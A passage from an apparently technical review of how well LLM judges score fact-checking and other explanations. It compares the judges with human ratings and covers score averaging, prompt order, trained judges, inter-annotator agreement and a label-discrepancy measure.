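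The average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons across all the judges, data and prompt formats. When judges scored RewardBench answers one at a time without writing any reasoning first, using the average raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

Much of the difference came from ties. The most likely scores were equal for 17% of the pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. For these pairs, the averages still identified the better answer 72% of the time with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama. A finer scale is not a good substitute for averaging, since GPT-4o produced slightly more ties with 99 possible scores than with nine, perhaps because it kept using the same few numbers.

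The same paper proposes a cautious average, which subtracts a penalty from the mean when the judge gives some probability to low scores. The penalty is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean, with scores above the mean counting as zero. In the first G-Eval example, the penalty is 0.85, so the score drops from 3.70 to 2.85. The method is appealing for fact-checking, where a small chance of a serious error should count for a lot, but it raised accuracy on RewardBench by at most 0.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and Llama.

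These experiments measure whether a judge and people prefer the same chatbot answer. They are good evidence that the probabilities contain information that a whole number leaves out, but they don't show that a soundness score of 3.70 is closer than a 4 to the score a person would give.

### Score first or reasoning first?

A model writes its reply from beginning to end, so the judge's reasoning can affect the score only if it comes before the score, and anything the judge adds afterward is a justification after the fact.

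Macocco and colleagues found that the judge agreed more closely with human ratings when it gave its score before any explanation. They had adapted their prompts from an earlier study in which the explanation came first. Putting the score first also reduced each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10. For the 800 judgements of a RAWFC evaluation, that would mean 8,000 tokens instead of about 120,000. They don't report how much the agreement improved, and their criteria were fairly simple, such as whether a passage mentions carrots.

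Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that reasoning can hurt because writing out one line of argument largely commits the judge to the score that follows from it. Before any reasoning, the judge's probabilities reflect several ways of looking at a text. With GPT-4o on RewardBench, reasoning reduced the spread of the scores from about 10% of the scale to 4%, so the average carried little more information than the most likely score.

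Whether reasoning helps depends partly on how the program extracts the score. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time, reasoning raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1% if the program took the most likely score, but lowered it from 88.0% to 87.4% if the program took the average. For Llama, reasoning lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with the most likely score and by 6.6 with the average.

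Other results favour letting the judge reason. Chiang and Lee found that having ChatGPT explain its ratings consistently improved their correlation with human ratings, and that asking for only a number, as G-Eval does, was suboptimal. Zhu and colleagues' mathematics judges agreed with students barely more than chance would predict until the judges had room to work through the problem.

The results most likely differ because the best order depends on the criterion. A judge can probably assess readability from a first pass over the text. Soundness can require it to identify an argument's premises and check each step, which is closer to the mathematics problems. None of these studies compared the two orders on fact-checking explanations, so this is a guess. Sampling could combine the advantages of both orders, because a judge that runs 20 times at temperature 1 can reason differently each time,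 and the average score reflects every run. It would also require by far the most computation.

### One criterion per call or several?

L-Defense has four criteria, and scoring them all in one prompt takes a quarter as many calls as scoring them separately. But the judge then produces each score from text that includes the earlier scores. A judge that has just given an explanation a 5 for misleadingness may also mark it down for soundness, and experiments have shown that one question can change the answer to the next. Probabilities don't solve this, because those for the second criterion already depend on the score for the first.

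Macocco and colleagues used a separate call for each criterion and told the judge what to disregard. When scoring fluency, for example, the judge should ignore completeness, relevance and informativeness. Separate calls prevent one score from directly influencing another, but a fluent style can still raise the soundness score if the judge confuses fluency with soundness.

### Judges trained for the task

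To train and test their judges, Feher and colleagues had their own systems generate 2,621 explanations of claims that the BBC, Full Fact or FactCheck.org had checked. Three crowd workers from a pool of 41 then rated each explanation's overall quality and answered four yes-or-no questions about it: does it contradict the article, does it contradict itself, does it contain information that isn't in the article (hallucination), and is it convincing?

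All three workers agreed on only 12% to 24% of the explanations, depending on the question, while three people tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time. Feher and colleagues therefore kept only the workers who agreed with their peers more than 75% of the time on average. When this left a tie on contradictions or hallucination, they used ChatGPT's answer to break it.

They then trained two sizes of DeBERTa, a model that classifies text but doesn't generate it, with a separate copy for each question. They trained the models on 2,100 explanations and tested them on 521. The table gives the results as Matthews correlation coefficients (0 is chance).

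| Question | "Yes" labels | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the article | 384 of 2,488 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Contradicts itself | 135 of 2,621 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Hallucination | 167 of 2,621 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Convincing | 863 of 2,206 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The larger model did well on the first three questions but learned almost nothing about convincingness. Feher and colleagues plausibly attribute the poor result on convincingness to the question's subjectivity. But it was also the only question for which ChatGPT didn't break ties, and having a single tie-breaker may have made the other labels more consistent and so easier to learn. If so, the good results reflect agreement with ChatGPT as well as with people. They also rest on few positive cases, since a test set of 521 explanations would contain only about 27 that contradict themselves.

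For overall quality, the larger model's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.30 with the human ratings. Its average error was not significantly lower than the error from giving every explanation the average rating. The model could help rank explanations roughly, but its score for any single explanation would mean little. This is discouraging for soundness, because *seeming* valid is much closer to being convincing than to being free of contradictions.

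Part of the difficulty is that a sound explanation and an unsound one in ordinary training data probably also differ in topic, length and style, so the model can't learn which difference decided the label. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) address this in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. For each labelled response, a language model writes a second response to the same query, as similar as possible but with the opposite label. Another model checks the pair in both orders, and the pair enters the training data only if both checks confirm the intended labels.

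Zangooei and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on both tasks together: labelling single responses, and picking the response in a pair that meets the criterion. In training, it learned to write a short rationale before each answer. In use, it judges one response at a time. The training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks:

L = w × L_single + (1 − w) × L_pair

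Here, w is the share of single responses in the training data. An alternative is to train one model per task and average their parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Averaging moves every parameter by the same fraction of the distance between its values in the two models, even where the pairs provide no useful information. Joint training can leave a parameter near its best value for single responses if changing it has little effect on the errors for pairs.

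They tested the judge on six yes-or-no criteria, including hallucination and correctness. They measured macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" cases equal weight even if one is rarer. The untrained model averaged 74.5 out of 100. Training on single responses alone raised this to 87.9, and adding the pairs raised it to 90.4. The averaged models reached at most 86.6. Most of the improvement came from training on single responses, but adding the pairs raised the score on all six criteria, most of all on hallucination, from 94.9 to 99.6. On one criterion, whether a response leaks unsafe content, the gain was within the normal variation between runs.

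The trained judge also beat much larger models that had only a prompt. The best of these, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 78.6. The comparison favours the small model, which was trained on labelled examples from the same datasets. Still, it suggests that a general chatbot can apply a criterion quite differently from how its users intend, and that a few lines of definition may not fix this.

None of the six criteria is a graded scale. For scores from 1 to 5, Zangooei and colleagues propose editing a response so that its score moves up or down by one level, with a pair of responses for each boundary between neighbouring scores. L-Defense produces two explanations for each claim, but they don't work as pairs of this kind because they draw on different sentences and can differ in almost everything. A suitable pair for soundness would differ only in the reasoning. One version might state that the reports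 cover every ruling of that year and mention none on impeachment, so the claim is false. The other would be identical except that the reports cover only a single week.

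## How closely do the scores match human ratings?

When people and an automatic judge scored the same fact-checking explanations, they ranked the competing systems in a similar order, especially on misleadingness. But on soundness, informativeness and readability, the judge scored model-written explanations about one point higher than people did. People also disagreed a good deal with each other about individual explanations, which limits how closely any judge could match them.

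### Ten volunteers and six systems

Wang and colleagues had ten English-speaking adult volunteers rate the explanations that six systems gave for 30 claims chosen at random from the RAWFC test set. The volunteers did much the same task as the judge, ChatGPT, using the same four criteria. If each volunteer rated every explanation, each gave 720 marks across 180 explanations. The L-Defense paper doesn't give the judge's version, but the scores for the full test set reappear in the later G-Defense paper, where the judge was GPT-3.5.

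The six systems were:

- Oracle: ChatGPT receives the claim and its gold label, and explains why the label is right. It can't pick the wrong verdict, so Wang and colleagues treat its scores as a ceiling. It gets no news reports, so any facts have to come from the model itself.
- CofCED: this older system uses a small language model to compare the claim with every sentence in the news reports, and narrows the sentences down in stages. Its explanation consists of the six sentences that it ranks highest.
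- ChatGPT-claim: ChatGPT predicts a verdict and explains it from the claim alone.
- ChatGPT-full: ChatGPT also receives all the news reports, which average 157 sentences per claim.
- L-Defense (LLaMA2) and L-Defense (ChatGPT): these two versions differ in which model writes the competing explanations. LLaMA2 is much smaller than ChatGPT.

All the systems except Oracle misclassify many claims. L-Defense is the most accurate of these, while ChatGPT-full correctly classifies only 45% of the claims in the full test set, averaged across classes. When a system's verdict is wrong, its explanation usually supports that wrong verdict.

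The table gives the average scores for the 30 claims, with the judge's score first and the volunteers' second. Lower is better for misleadingness, and higher is better for the rest.

| System | Misleadingness | Informativeness | Soundness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.53 / 1.47 | 4.50 / 3.61 | 4.77 / 3.89 | 4.77 / 3.86 |
| CofCED | 2.90 / 2.46 | 2.77 / 2.91 | 2.87 / 2.47 | 2.47 / 2.44 |
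| ChatGPT-full | 2.07 / 2.22 | 4.43 / 3.22 | 4.67 / 3.38 | 4.73 / 3.57 |
| ChatGPT-claim | 2.33 / 2.68 | 4.17 / 2.68 | 4.43 / 2.84 | 4.63 / 3.27 |
| L-Defense (LLaMA2) | 1.87 / 2.12 | 4.50 / 3.48 | 4.67 / 3.37 | 4.67 / 3.49 |
| L-Defense (ChatGPT) | 1.77 / 1.97 | 4.40 / 3.68 | 4.60 / 3.52 | 4.53 / 3.56 |

### Do the judge and people rank the systems alike?

Wang and colleagues call the two sets of rankings largely consistent. They don't report a correlation, but the table contains enough to calculate one. On misleadingness, the judge and the volunteers put the first four systems in the same order and disagreed only about the last two: the volunteers found ChatGPT-claim the most misleading, while the judge gave the worst score to CofCED. Without ties, Spearman's correlation is

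ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Two systems are one place off, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. The table below shows the same calculation for all four criteria, with a correction for ties. All of these correlations are arithmetic from the published averages.

| Criterion | All six systems | Without CofCED |
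|---|---|---|
| Misleadingness | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Informativeness | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Soundness | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Readability | 0.83 | 0.70 |

With only six systems, a fairly high correlation can occur by chance. Only six of the 720 possible orders match the volunteers' misleadingness ranking as closely as the judge's did, which is good evidence that the judge did better than chance. The evidence is weaker for informativeness, where more than a tenth of the possible orders would do as well as the judge's.

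Beating a random order is also easy because CofCED differs so clearly from the other systems. The other five produce connected prose, while CofCED produces six sentences from different reports, many of them ungrammatical. Almost any measure that detected this would rank CofCED last for readability, as the judge and the volunteers both did. Without CofCED, the correlation drops on every criterion except misleadingness. Pearson's correlation is even more sensitive to such an outlier, and for readability it falls from 0.94 to 0.53.

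Choosing between two similar systems is a harder test for the judge, and developers will face that choice more often. The two versions of L-Defense are an example. The volunteers gave the ChatGPT version better scores on all four criteria. The judge also scored the ChatGPT version better on misleadingness, but it scored the LLaMA2 version higher on the other three. The differences are at most 0.2 points and could be noise in either set of scores. They are still some evidence against the simple explanation that ChatGPT favours its own writing, because it gave another model's text higher scores on three of the four criteria.

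Wang and colleagues also don't report how often the judge and the volunteers gave the same explanation similar scores, and this can't be worked out from six averages.

### The judge's extra point

For informativeness, soundness and readability, the judge's average scores are 0.7 to 1.6 points higher than the volunteers' for the five systems that write their own text. For CofCED, the difference ranges from −0.1 to 0.4 (both ranges are calculated from the table). The judge therefore scores higher than people mainly when a language model wrote the text.

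The extra amount distorts comparisons because it differs between systems. It widens the lead of model-written explanations over extracted ones beyond what human ratings show. For informativeness, L-Defense (ChatGPT) scored 1.63 points higher than CofCED with the judge and 0.77 points higher with the volunteers, so a paper that reported only the judge's scores would roughly double the advantage.

It also matters for anyone who wants to set a minimum score. Suppose a website published only explanations from systems that average at least 4 for soundness. All five systems that write their own text would qualify by the judge's scores, but none would by the volunteers' scores, not even Oracle, which always has the right label.

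The judge's scores cluster near the top of the scale, so they also distinguish less between good and bad systems. The volunteers' average soundness scores for the five systems range from 2.84 to 3.89, a spread of 1.05 points, while the judge's averages have a spread of 0.34. Most of that difference in spread comes from ChatGPT-claim, which has no evidence to work with. The volunteers found it the most misleading system and gave it low marks for informativeness and soundness, while the judge gave it more than 4 for both.

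One possible reason is that people who think an explanation is misleading mark it down on everything. In the volunteers' scores, the five systems rank in nearly the same order on every criterion. If so, GPT-3.5 scored the criteria more independently, which arguably fits the definitions better. Another possible reason is that GPT-3.5 missed problems that the volunteers noticed. The average scores don't show which reason is correct.

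The judge's published soundness score for CofCED looks odd. It is 2.87 on the 30 claims but only 1.93 on the full test set of 200, while CofCED's other three scores differ by less than 0.2. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1, the average of 30 random claims would rarely be more than 0.4 away from the full average. The difference could come from an unusual sample or a misprint. If the true score on the 30 claims were 1.87, for example, CofCED would still rank last and the correlation would be unchanged, but the judge's score would be 0.6 points below the volunteers' and the contrast between extracted and model-written text would be even larger.

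### Five annotators who disagree about single explanations

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in their G-Defense paper, using five English-speaking adults and 30 RAWFC claims. G-Defense splits a claim into smaller claims, writes an explanation for and against each one, and shows the reader a graph of how the smaller claims relate to the original. The annotators rated G-Defense better than every system except Oracle on all four criteria, and the judge's scores on RAWFC ranked it about the same.

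One disagreement between the human raters and the judge appears in both papers. The annotators rated ChatGPT-claim lowest for informativeness, as did the ten volunteers for L-Defense, whereas the judge scored CofCED lowest by more than a point both times. The human raters probably placed CofCED higher because its sentences come from news reports and so contain information, however badly they fit together, while ChatGPT-claim can add only what the model already contains. If so, the judge lowered CofCED's informativeness score because of its form, although the criterion is supposed to measure content.

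The comparison in the G-Defense paper is looser than the earlier one, because the human averages cover 30 claims and the judge's cover all 200. Unlike the L-Defense paper, it also reports how much the annotators agreed. They agreed very little on individual scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36 for misleadingness and between 0.10 and 0.13 for the other three criteria (0 means chance agreement).

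Wang and colleagues argue that annotators may use the scale in different but consistent ways, so one person's 3 might be another's 4. When they normalised the scores to allow for this, alpha rose to between 0.23 and 0.30 for informativeness, soundness and readability, but barely changed for misleadingness. Differences in how annotators use the scale therefore explain some of the disagreement, but most of it remains.

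The annotators agreed much better about which systems were best. To measure this, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's W, which compares several people's rankings of the same things. It adds up the ranks that each system receives and measures how widely the totals vary. If everyone gives the same ranking, the totals are as far apart as possible and W is 1. If the rankings cancel out completely, all the totals are equal and W is 0. For m annotators and n systems, the formula is

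W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. W was highest for misleadingness, at 0.79. Soundness came next with 0.69, then informativeness (0.66) and readability (0.64), and all four values are significantly better than chance.

These numbers look more impressive than they are, because five people who ranked the systems at random would still have an average W of 0.2. The average Spearman correlation between two annotators is easier to interpret, and it follows from W:

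average correlation = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

With five annotators, the W of 0.64 for readability corresponds to an average correlation of 0.55 between pairs of annotators, so they agreed only moderately even on how to rank the systems. For misleadingness, the average correlation is 0.74.

People can rank systems fairly consistently even though they hardly agree on single scores, mostly because averaging reduces noise. For example, if the systems differ in quality with a variance of 0.25, and each score also contains random variation with a variance of 1, from the particular claim, the annotator's mood and so on, the correlation between two annotators' single scores would be 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.20. If each annotator's scores were averaged over 30 claims, the random variance would shrink to 1/30, and the correlation would rise to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.033), or 0.88. The real annotators agreed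 less than that about the systems, perhaps because they also had lasting preferences, such as for short or long explanations, which averaging over claims doesn't remove.

### How well could a perfect judge do?

Imagine a perfect judge whose score for each explanation is exactly the average that a huge crowd of annotators like these would give. Its correlation with a single annotator would still be below 1, because that annotator's scores are noisy. In the simplest statistical model, the highest possible correlation is the square root of the agreement between annotators. If five annotators' scores are averaged, the agreement rises from α to

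5α / (1 + 4α)

and the limit is the square root of that. The table applies this to the G-Defense annotators. It uses the normalised alphas, because a correlation ignores a constant offset anyway. The last three columns are arithmetic and only approximate.

| Criterion | Alpha | Normalised alpha | Kendall's W | Average correlation between two rankings | Limit with one annotator | Limit with the average of five |
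|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleadingness | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Informativeness | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Soundness | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Readability | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

A correlation of 0.45 between a judge's readability scores and one person's would be close to the best possible result, but the same correlation with the average of five people's scores would leave a lot of room for improvement. A reported correlation therefore means little without knowing how many people gave the human scores and how well they agreed.

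However, when annotators agree this loosely, a researcher can always blame a judge's poor results on them, and the data won't show whether that is fair. The average rating may also not be what the researcher wants to measure. If only one annotator in five notices that an explanation's last step doesn't follow, the average will be high, and a judge that gives a low score because of that error will look less accurate.

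### Forecasts: does the explanation contain the key points?

Judges do much better with a definite question and a reference answer. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025), language models predicted quantities such as road traffic from past figures and a short text. Each model first explained how the text should affect its forecast. The researchers wrote a correct explanation for every task, and five people verified each one. A judge then answered yes or no to whether the model's explanation contained the key points of the correct one.

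For example, the text might mention that a restaurant expects three times its usual orders between 17:00 and 23:00 on Valentine's Day. An explanation that predicts triple the usual orders that evening passes, even if worded differently. An explanation fails if it predicts only double, or no orders because the restaurant will be closed.

Ashok and colleagues compared three judges with people on 60 explanations. They recruited 15 annotators in three groups of five, and each group rated 20 explanations. The majority vote counted as the human answer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each matched the majority on 91.7% of the explanations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it on 93.3%, with a kappa of 0.84. A judge that always answered yes would have matched it on 68.3%, with a kappa of 0.

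The annotators agreed with one another less than the judges agreed with the majority. Their Fleiss's kappa, the version for more than two raters, was only 0.50. Some people answered yes for 40% of the explanations and others for 90%, much as the fact-checking annotators differed in how they used the scale. But at least four out of five people gave the same answer for 57 of the 60 explanations, so the majority vote was a stable reference for the judges.

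Taking a majority vote also reduced errors. Individually, the three judges made five, five and four errors, but their majority vote was wrong only once, so their errors must have fallen mostly on different explanations. This is encouraging for anyone who can afford three judges from different companies, though the errors would probably overlap more if all the judges shared a weakness, such as a bias toward fluent text.

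The question in this experiment is much easier than rating soundness from 1 to 5. For the Supreme Court claim, the equivalent question would be whether the explanation mentions that the story came from a blog post whose text didn't support its headline. A judge could probably answer that reliably if it had the Snopes article, but no such article exists for breaking news.

### Software failures: high agreement without much evidence

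A high percentage of matching answers can be misleading if nearly all the explanations are good. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, had GPT-5-mini explain why programs failed a test. Twelve people with a background in software engineering rated 24 of these explanations, three for each of eight bugs. They marked each one pass or fail on whether it identified the problem, set out a clear chain of causes, told the developer what to do, and was brief. The raters had a short description of the real cause.

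Three models from 2025 then judged the same explanations, 12 times each. The table shows how often their labels matched those of individual people. The second column is the share of human labels that were "pass", which is also how often a judge that passed everything would match the human labels.

| Criterion | Always "pass" | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Grok-4.1-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 89.6% |
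| Clear chain of causes | 78.1% | 70.8% | 75.3% | 76.7% |
| Tells the developer what to do | 90.3% | 84.7% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Brevity | 58.3% | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.6% |

The judges agreed with human ratings little better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published shares, between −0.02 and 0.16 for all twelve combinations of judge and criterion. As the second column shows, only GPT-5-mini on brevity did better than a judge that passes everything, and only by 0.4 percentage points. Grok-4.1-fast did pass every explanation on whether it tells the developer what to do. These results make it hard to accept Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that such judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria.

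But this doesn't prove the judges are bad either. The published consistency figures imply that at least half of the people passed every one of the 24 explanations on each of the first three criteria, so no fixed set of labels could have matched the individual people more often than "always pass" does. The experiment had no explanations that most people considered bad on these criteria, so it couldn't test whether a judge would catch one. Brevity is the exception, because there were some explanations that most people failed for being too long. The best possible labels for brevity would have matched 66.7% of the human ones, and no judge matched more than 58.7%.

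The judges were also more consistent than the people. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same answer all 12 times for 92% of the explanations on each of the first three criteria, while the 12 people were unanimous on 17% to 42%. The people were never unanimous on brevity, which they rated the hardest criterion to apply. A judge that passes nearly everything will be consistent, so consistency doesn't show that a judge agrees with people.

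Some other evidence suggests that the scores contain useful information. Porbeck and colleagues gave explanations to a model that then tried to fix the bug. In one set of runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, the fix passed the test in 89% of attempts when the explanation was in the top-scoring quarter, in 34% when it was in the bottom quarter, and in 50% without any explanation. These scores also include two automatic checks, of reading difficulty and of references to the code. Easier bugs could explain part of the difference, since they probably lead to both better explanations and more successful fixes. Still, a test like this avoids the problem of annotators disagreeing, because it only checks whether the fix works.

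### Flowers: similar averages, different judgements

*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares how LLM judges and people rate explanations of a simple classifier. The classifier is a small neural network that uses four measurements of an iris to decide whether it belongs to the species versicolor or virginica. One kind of explanation, LIME, lists how strongly each measurement pushed the decision towards either species. Another shows similar flowers and their species. A third condition has no explanation.

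In the experiment, 38 people, mostly researchers and students, guessed the species of a flower and then rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on five statements about whether they understood it and whether it was satisfying, complete, useful and trustworthy. The experimenters ran GPT-4o and the smaller model Mistral 38 times each on the same task, at a temperature of 0.7, and compared the group averages.

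GPT-4o's average ratings for LIME did not differ significantly from the human averages on any of the five statements. For explanations by similar flowers, they differed significantly on every statement except understanding. Mistral showed the reverse pattern, differing significantly from people on the same four statements for LIME and on none for similar flowers. When there was no explanation to rate, GPT-4o differed significantly from people on all five.

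A non-significant difference between averages is weak evidence of agreement, because the averages could match even if the judge gave high scores to the explanations that people rated poorly. The human ratings also showed no significant difference between LIME and similar flowers on any of the five statements, but the judges' ratings did, GPT-4o's on all five and Mistral's on four.

Part of the reason is that 38 runs of one model vary much less than 38 people do. The published test statistics imply that GPT-4o's average ratings for understanding varied between runs by a standard deviation of no more than about 0.2 points. With so little variation, even a tiny difference between two kinds of explanation becomes statistically significant. Adding runs only makes the estimate of that one model's average rating more precise.

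The guesses about the species also raise doubt about what the ratings mean. People guessed significantly better with an explanation than without one. GPT-4o's accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions, yet its ratings of usefulness differed greatly between having an explanation and having none. It can't have based those ratings on any help the explanation gave it. More likely, it made a reasonable guess at how useful such a text would normally be to people. The researchers conclude that the judges can assess explanations on subjective criteria but are not ready to replace people.

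### Which criteria and which judges agree best?

In the fact-checking comparisons, the judge's ranking of systems was closest to the human ranking on misleadingness, and the annotators also agreed with one another more about misleadingness than about any other criterion. In the forecasting experiment, agreement was high even for individual explanations. In both cases, raters compare the explanation with something definite, either a verdict or a reference text, so they are all answering the same question, though they can still get the comparison wrong.

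Agreement was worst on informativeness and brevity. Both are about how much information is enough, which depends on the reader's knowledge and patience. An expert on the Supreme Court would learn nothing from an explanation that gives a newcomer useful background. Describing the intended reader in the prompt could reduce this problem, though none of these experiments tested that.

Soundness and readability fall in between, and the evidence on them is harder to interpret. The fact-checking judge ranked systems well on both, but partly because CofCED was so obviously worse than the others. In the iris experiment, judges and people differed least on the statement about understanding, which is the closest to readability. Yet the G-Defense annotators agreed with each other on readability hardly better than chance until Wang and colleagues normalised their scores. Perhaps most of the explanations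 were so fluent that the annotators had only small differences to judge.

Newer judges don't clearly agree with people more than older ones do. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest agreement, on forecasts, but other models from 2025 had a kappa close to zero on software failures. The lower agreement may be partly because those models were cheaper. The bigger difference is probably that the forecasting judges had a yes-or-no question, a reference answer and many bad explanations, whereas nearly all the software explanations were acceptable. None of these experiments had an old and a new judge rate the same explanations alongside people, which would be the only direct test.

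The human comparisons described here for the four fact-checking criteria involve only GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues still used it for G-Defense in 2026, both to generate explanations and to judge them. They kept it as the generator to show that improvements came from their method and not from a newer model, but that reason doesn't apply to the judge. Repeating the L-Defense comparison with a newer judge would take only 720 new scores, because the human ratings already exist.

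## Does the misleadingness score show whether an explanation fits the verdict?

The misleadingness score is supposed to show whether an explanation fits the gold label, which may differ from the system's verdict. If a system argues well for a wrong verdict, the explanation fits that verdict but should still score badly. In practice, the score doesn't follow the gold label very closely either. On RAWFC, explanations of wrong verdicts seem to score only about one point worse than explanations of the right label, and CofCED, which copies disconnected sentences, is scored as more misleading than a system that is wrong more often.

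### Four things an explanation can be faithful to

Researchers use "faithful" for at least four relations, and an explanation can have some of them without the others. The explanation with the made-up denial in the Supreme Court example was "The Court's press office denied the story on the day it appeared, so the claim is false." Suppose the system's verdict is also "false", but it produced this label because most claims about Nancy Pelosi in its training data were false.

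| Faithful to | What one has to check | The invented explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The gold label | Does it support the fact-checkers' label? | Yes, both are "false" |
| The system's verdict | Does it support the label that the system gave? | Yes, both are "false" |
| The evidence | Do the reports support what it says? | No, none mentions a denial |
| The process | Did the stated reason lead to the verdict? | No, Pelosi's name did |

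L-Defense defines misleadingness only in relation to the gold label. If the system had written the same text but given the verdict "true", the text would contradict that verdict, but its misleadingness score should still be 1.

Such contradictions can arise because language models don't always argue for the label they receive. G-Defense had a model explain why it was true that the 22nd Amendment, which limits American presidents to two terms, was meant to prevent Franklin D. Roosevelt's re-election. The model wrote that the amendment was not meant to do that.

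One can measure whether an explanation fits the system's own verdict by adapting the "suggested class" question of Zarharan and colleagues and comparing the answer with that verdict. Scoring verdicts and reasoning separately also helps, because it reveals correct verdicts with poor reasoning. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) does this, using accuracy for the verdict and two judges, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, for the reasoning.

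Faithfulness to the evidence is also different from truth. Marinov (2025), in *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, points out that a correct explanation is unfaithful if it adds facts that the evidence doesn't contain, and that an incorrect one is faithful if it accurately repeats faulty evidence. This matters for L-Defense and G-Defense because they use unverified news reports as evidence.

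### Discrepancy

Wang and colleagues wanted to check the judge's misleadingness scores against something objective, so they introduced a measure called discrepancy. It turns the labels into numbers and takes the absolute difference:

D = |predicted label − gold label|

On RAWFC, false counts as 0, half-true as 2.5 and true as 5. On LIAR-RAW, the six labels range from 0 for pants-fire to 5 for true. A discrepancy of 0 means the verdict is correct.

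For the claim that the Obama administration was to blame for the shortage of N95 masks, Snopes's rating counts as "half-true", or 2.5. L-Defense also predicted "half-true", so its discrepancy is 0. CofCED and ChatGPT-full both predicted "false" (0), so each has a discrepancy of |0 − 2.5| = 2.5.

But their explanations are very different. Wang and colleagues show that ChatGPT-full's explanation includes the fact that the administration in office during the pandemic had failed to restock the masks, which is half of what Snopes found. The top three sentences from CofCED are about a worldwide shortage of protective equipment, the American death toll and Obama's advice not to wear masks. None of them helps a reader decide who was to blame. Discrepancy doesn't measure this difference because it is calculated only from the label.

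The measure is also lenient about wrong labels. A system that always answered "half-true" would have an average discrepancy of 1.66 on the RAWFC test set (calculated from the number of claims with each label), which is better than either version of ChatGPT. On LIAR-RAW it would get 1.29, which only G-Defense beats. Such a system would be useless, but it would score well because "half-true" is never far from the gold label.

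### Do the two measures agree?

In the G-Defense paper, Wang and colleagues describe a "strong correlation" between discrepancy and misleadingness, and take it as further evidence that their evaluation is reliable. They had been more cautious in the L-Defense paper, where they called the similar trends a partial validation. These are the published averages, with lower numbers better throughout:

| System | Discrepancy, RAWFC | Misleadingness, RAWFC | Discrepancy, LIAR-RAW | Misleadingness, LIAR-RAW |
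|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | – | 1.52 | – | 1.85 |
| G-Defense | 1.00 | 1.87 | 1.26 | 2.02 |
| L-Defense (ChatGPT) | 1.30 | 1.91 | 1.31 | 2.06 |
| L-Defense (LLaMA2) | 1.30 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 2.20 |
| CofCED | 1.53 | 2.74 | 1.33 | 3.64 |
| ChatGPT-claim | 1.70 | 1.97 | 1.39 | 2.27 |
| ChatGPT-full | 1.81 | 2.07 | 1.39 | 2.29 |

Wang and colleagues don't report the correlation, but it can be calculated from the table for six systems. Oracle is left out because it receives the gold label and so has no discrepancy score.

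| Correlation | RAWFC | LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, six systems | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Pearson, without CofCED | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Spearman, six systems | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Spearman, without CofCED | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation is strong for the five systems that write their own text. Including CofCED makes Pearson's correlation weak on RAWFC and almost zero on LIAR-RAW. Spearman's correlation stays fairly high because CofCED is only a few places out of order in the ranking. Six systems are too few for any of these figures to be precise.

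Even without CofCED, misleadingness scores vary surprisingly little. On RAWFC, G-Defense's discrepancy is 45% lower than ChatGPT-full's, but its misleadingness score is only 0.2 points lower. These systems rank in nearly the same order on both measures, but the gaps between them look very different in size.

One can also estimate how the judge scored explanations of wrong verdicts. ChatGPT-full is right about 45% of the time on RAWFC. If its explanations of correct verdicts scored the same as Oracle's, at 1.52, then the average w for its wrong verdicts has to satisfy

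0.45 × 1.52 + 0.55 × w = 2.07

which gives w ≈ 2.5. The same calculation gives between 2.4 and 2.6 for each of the other four systems that write their own text. If the judge had followed the definition, a verdict that was half a scale off might have scored 3, and a complete reversal 5. About a third of ChatGPT-full's errors must be complete reversals to produce its discrepancy of 1.81, so its wrong verdicts should have averaged about 3.7.

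The estimate is rough because Oracle's explanations may not be typical of correct ones. Still, it suggests that the judge often gave fairly good misleadingness scores to explanations of the wrong verdict. This would make sense if the judge didn't receive the gold label, but it's unclear from the published descriptions whether it did.

For CofCED the calculation gives 4.0. The judge probably also gave poor scores to many of CofCED's explanations when the verdict was right, since its wrong verdicts are unlikely to be that much worse than the other systems'.

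### Why does CofCED look so misleading?

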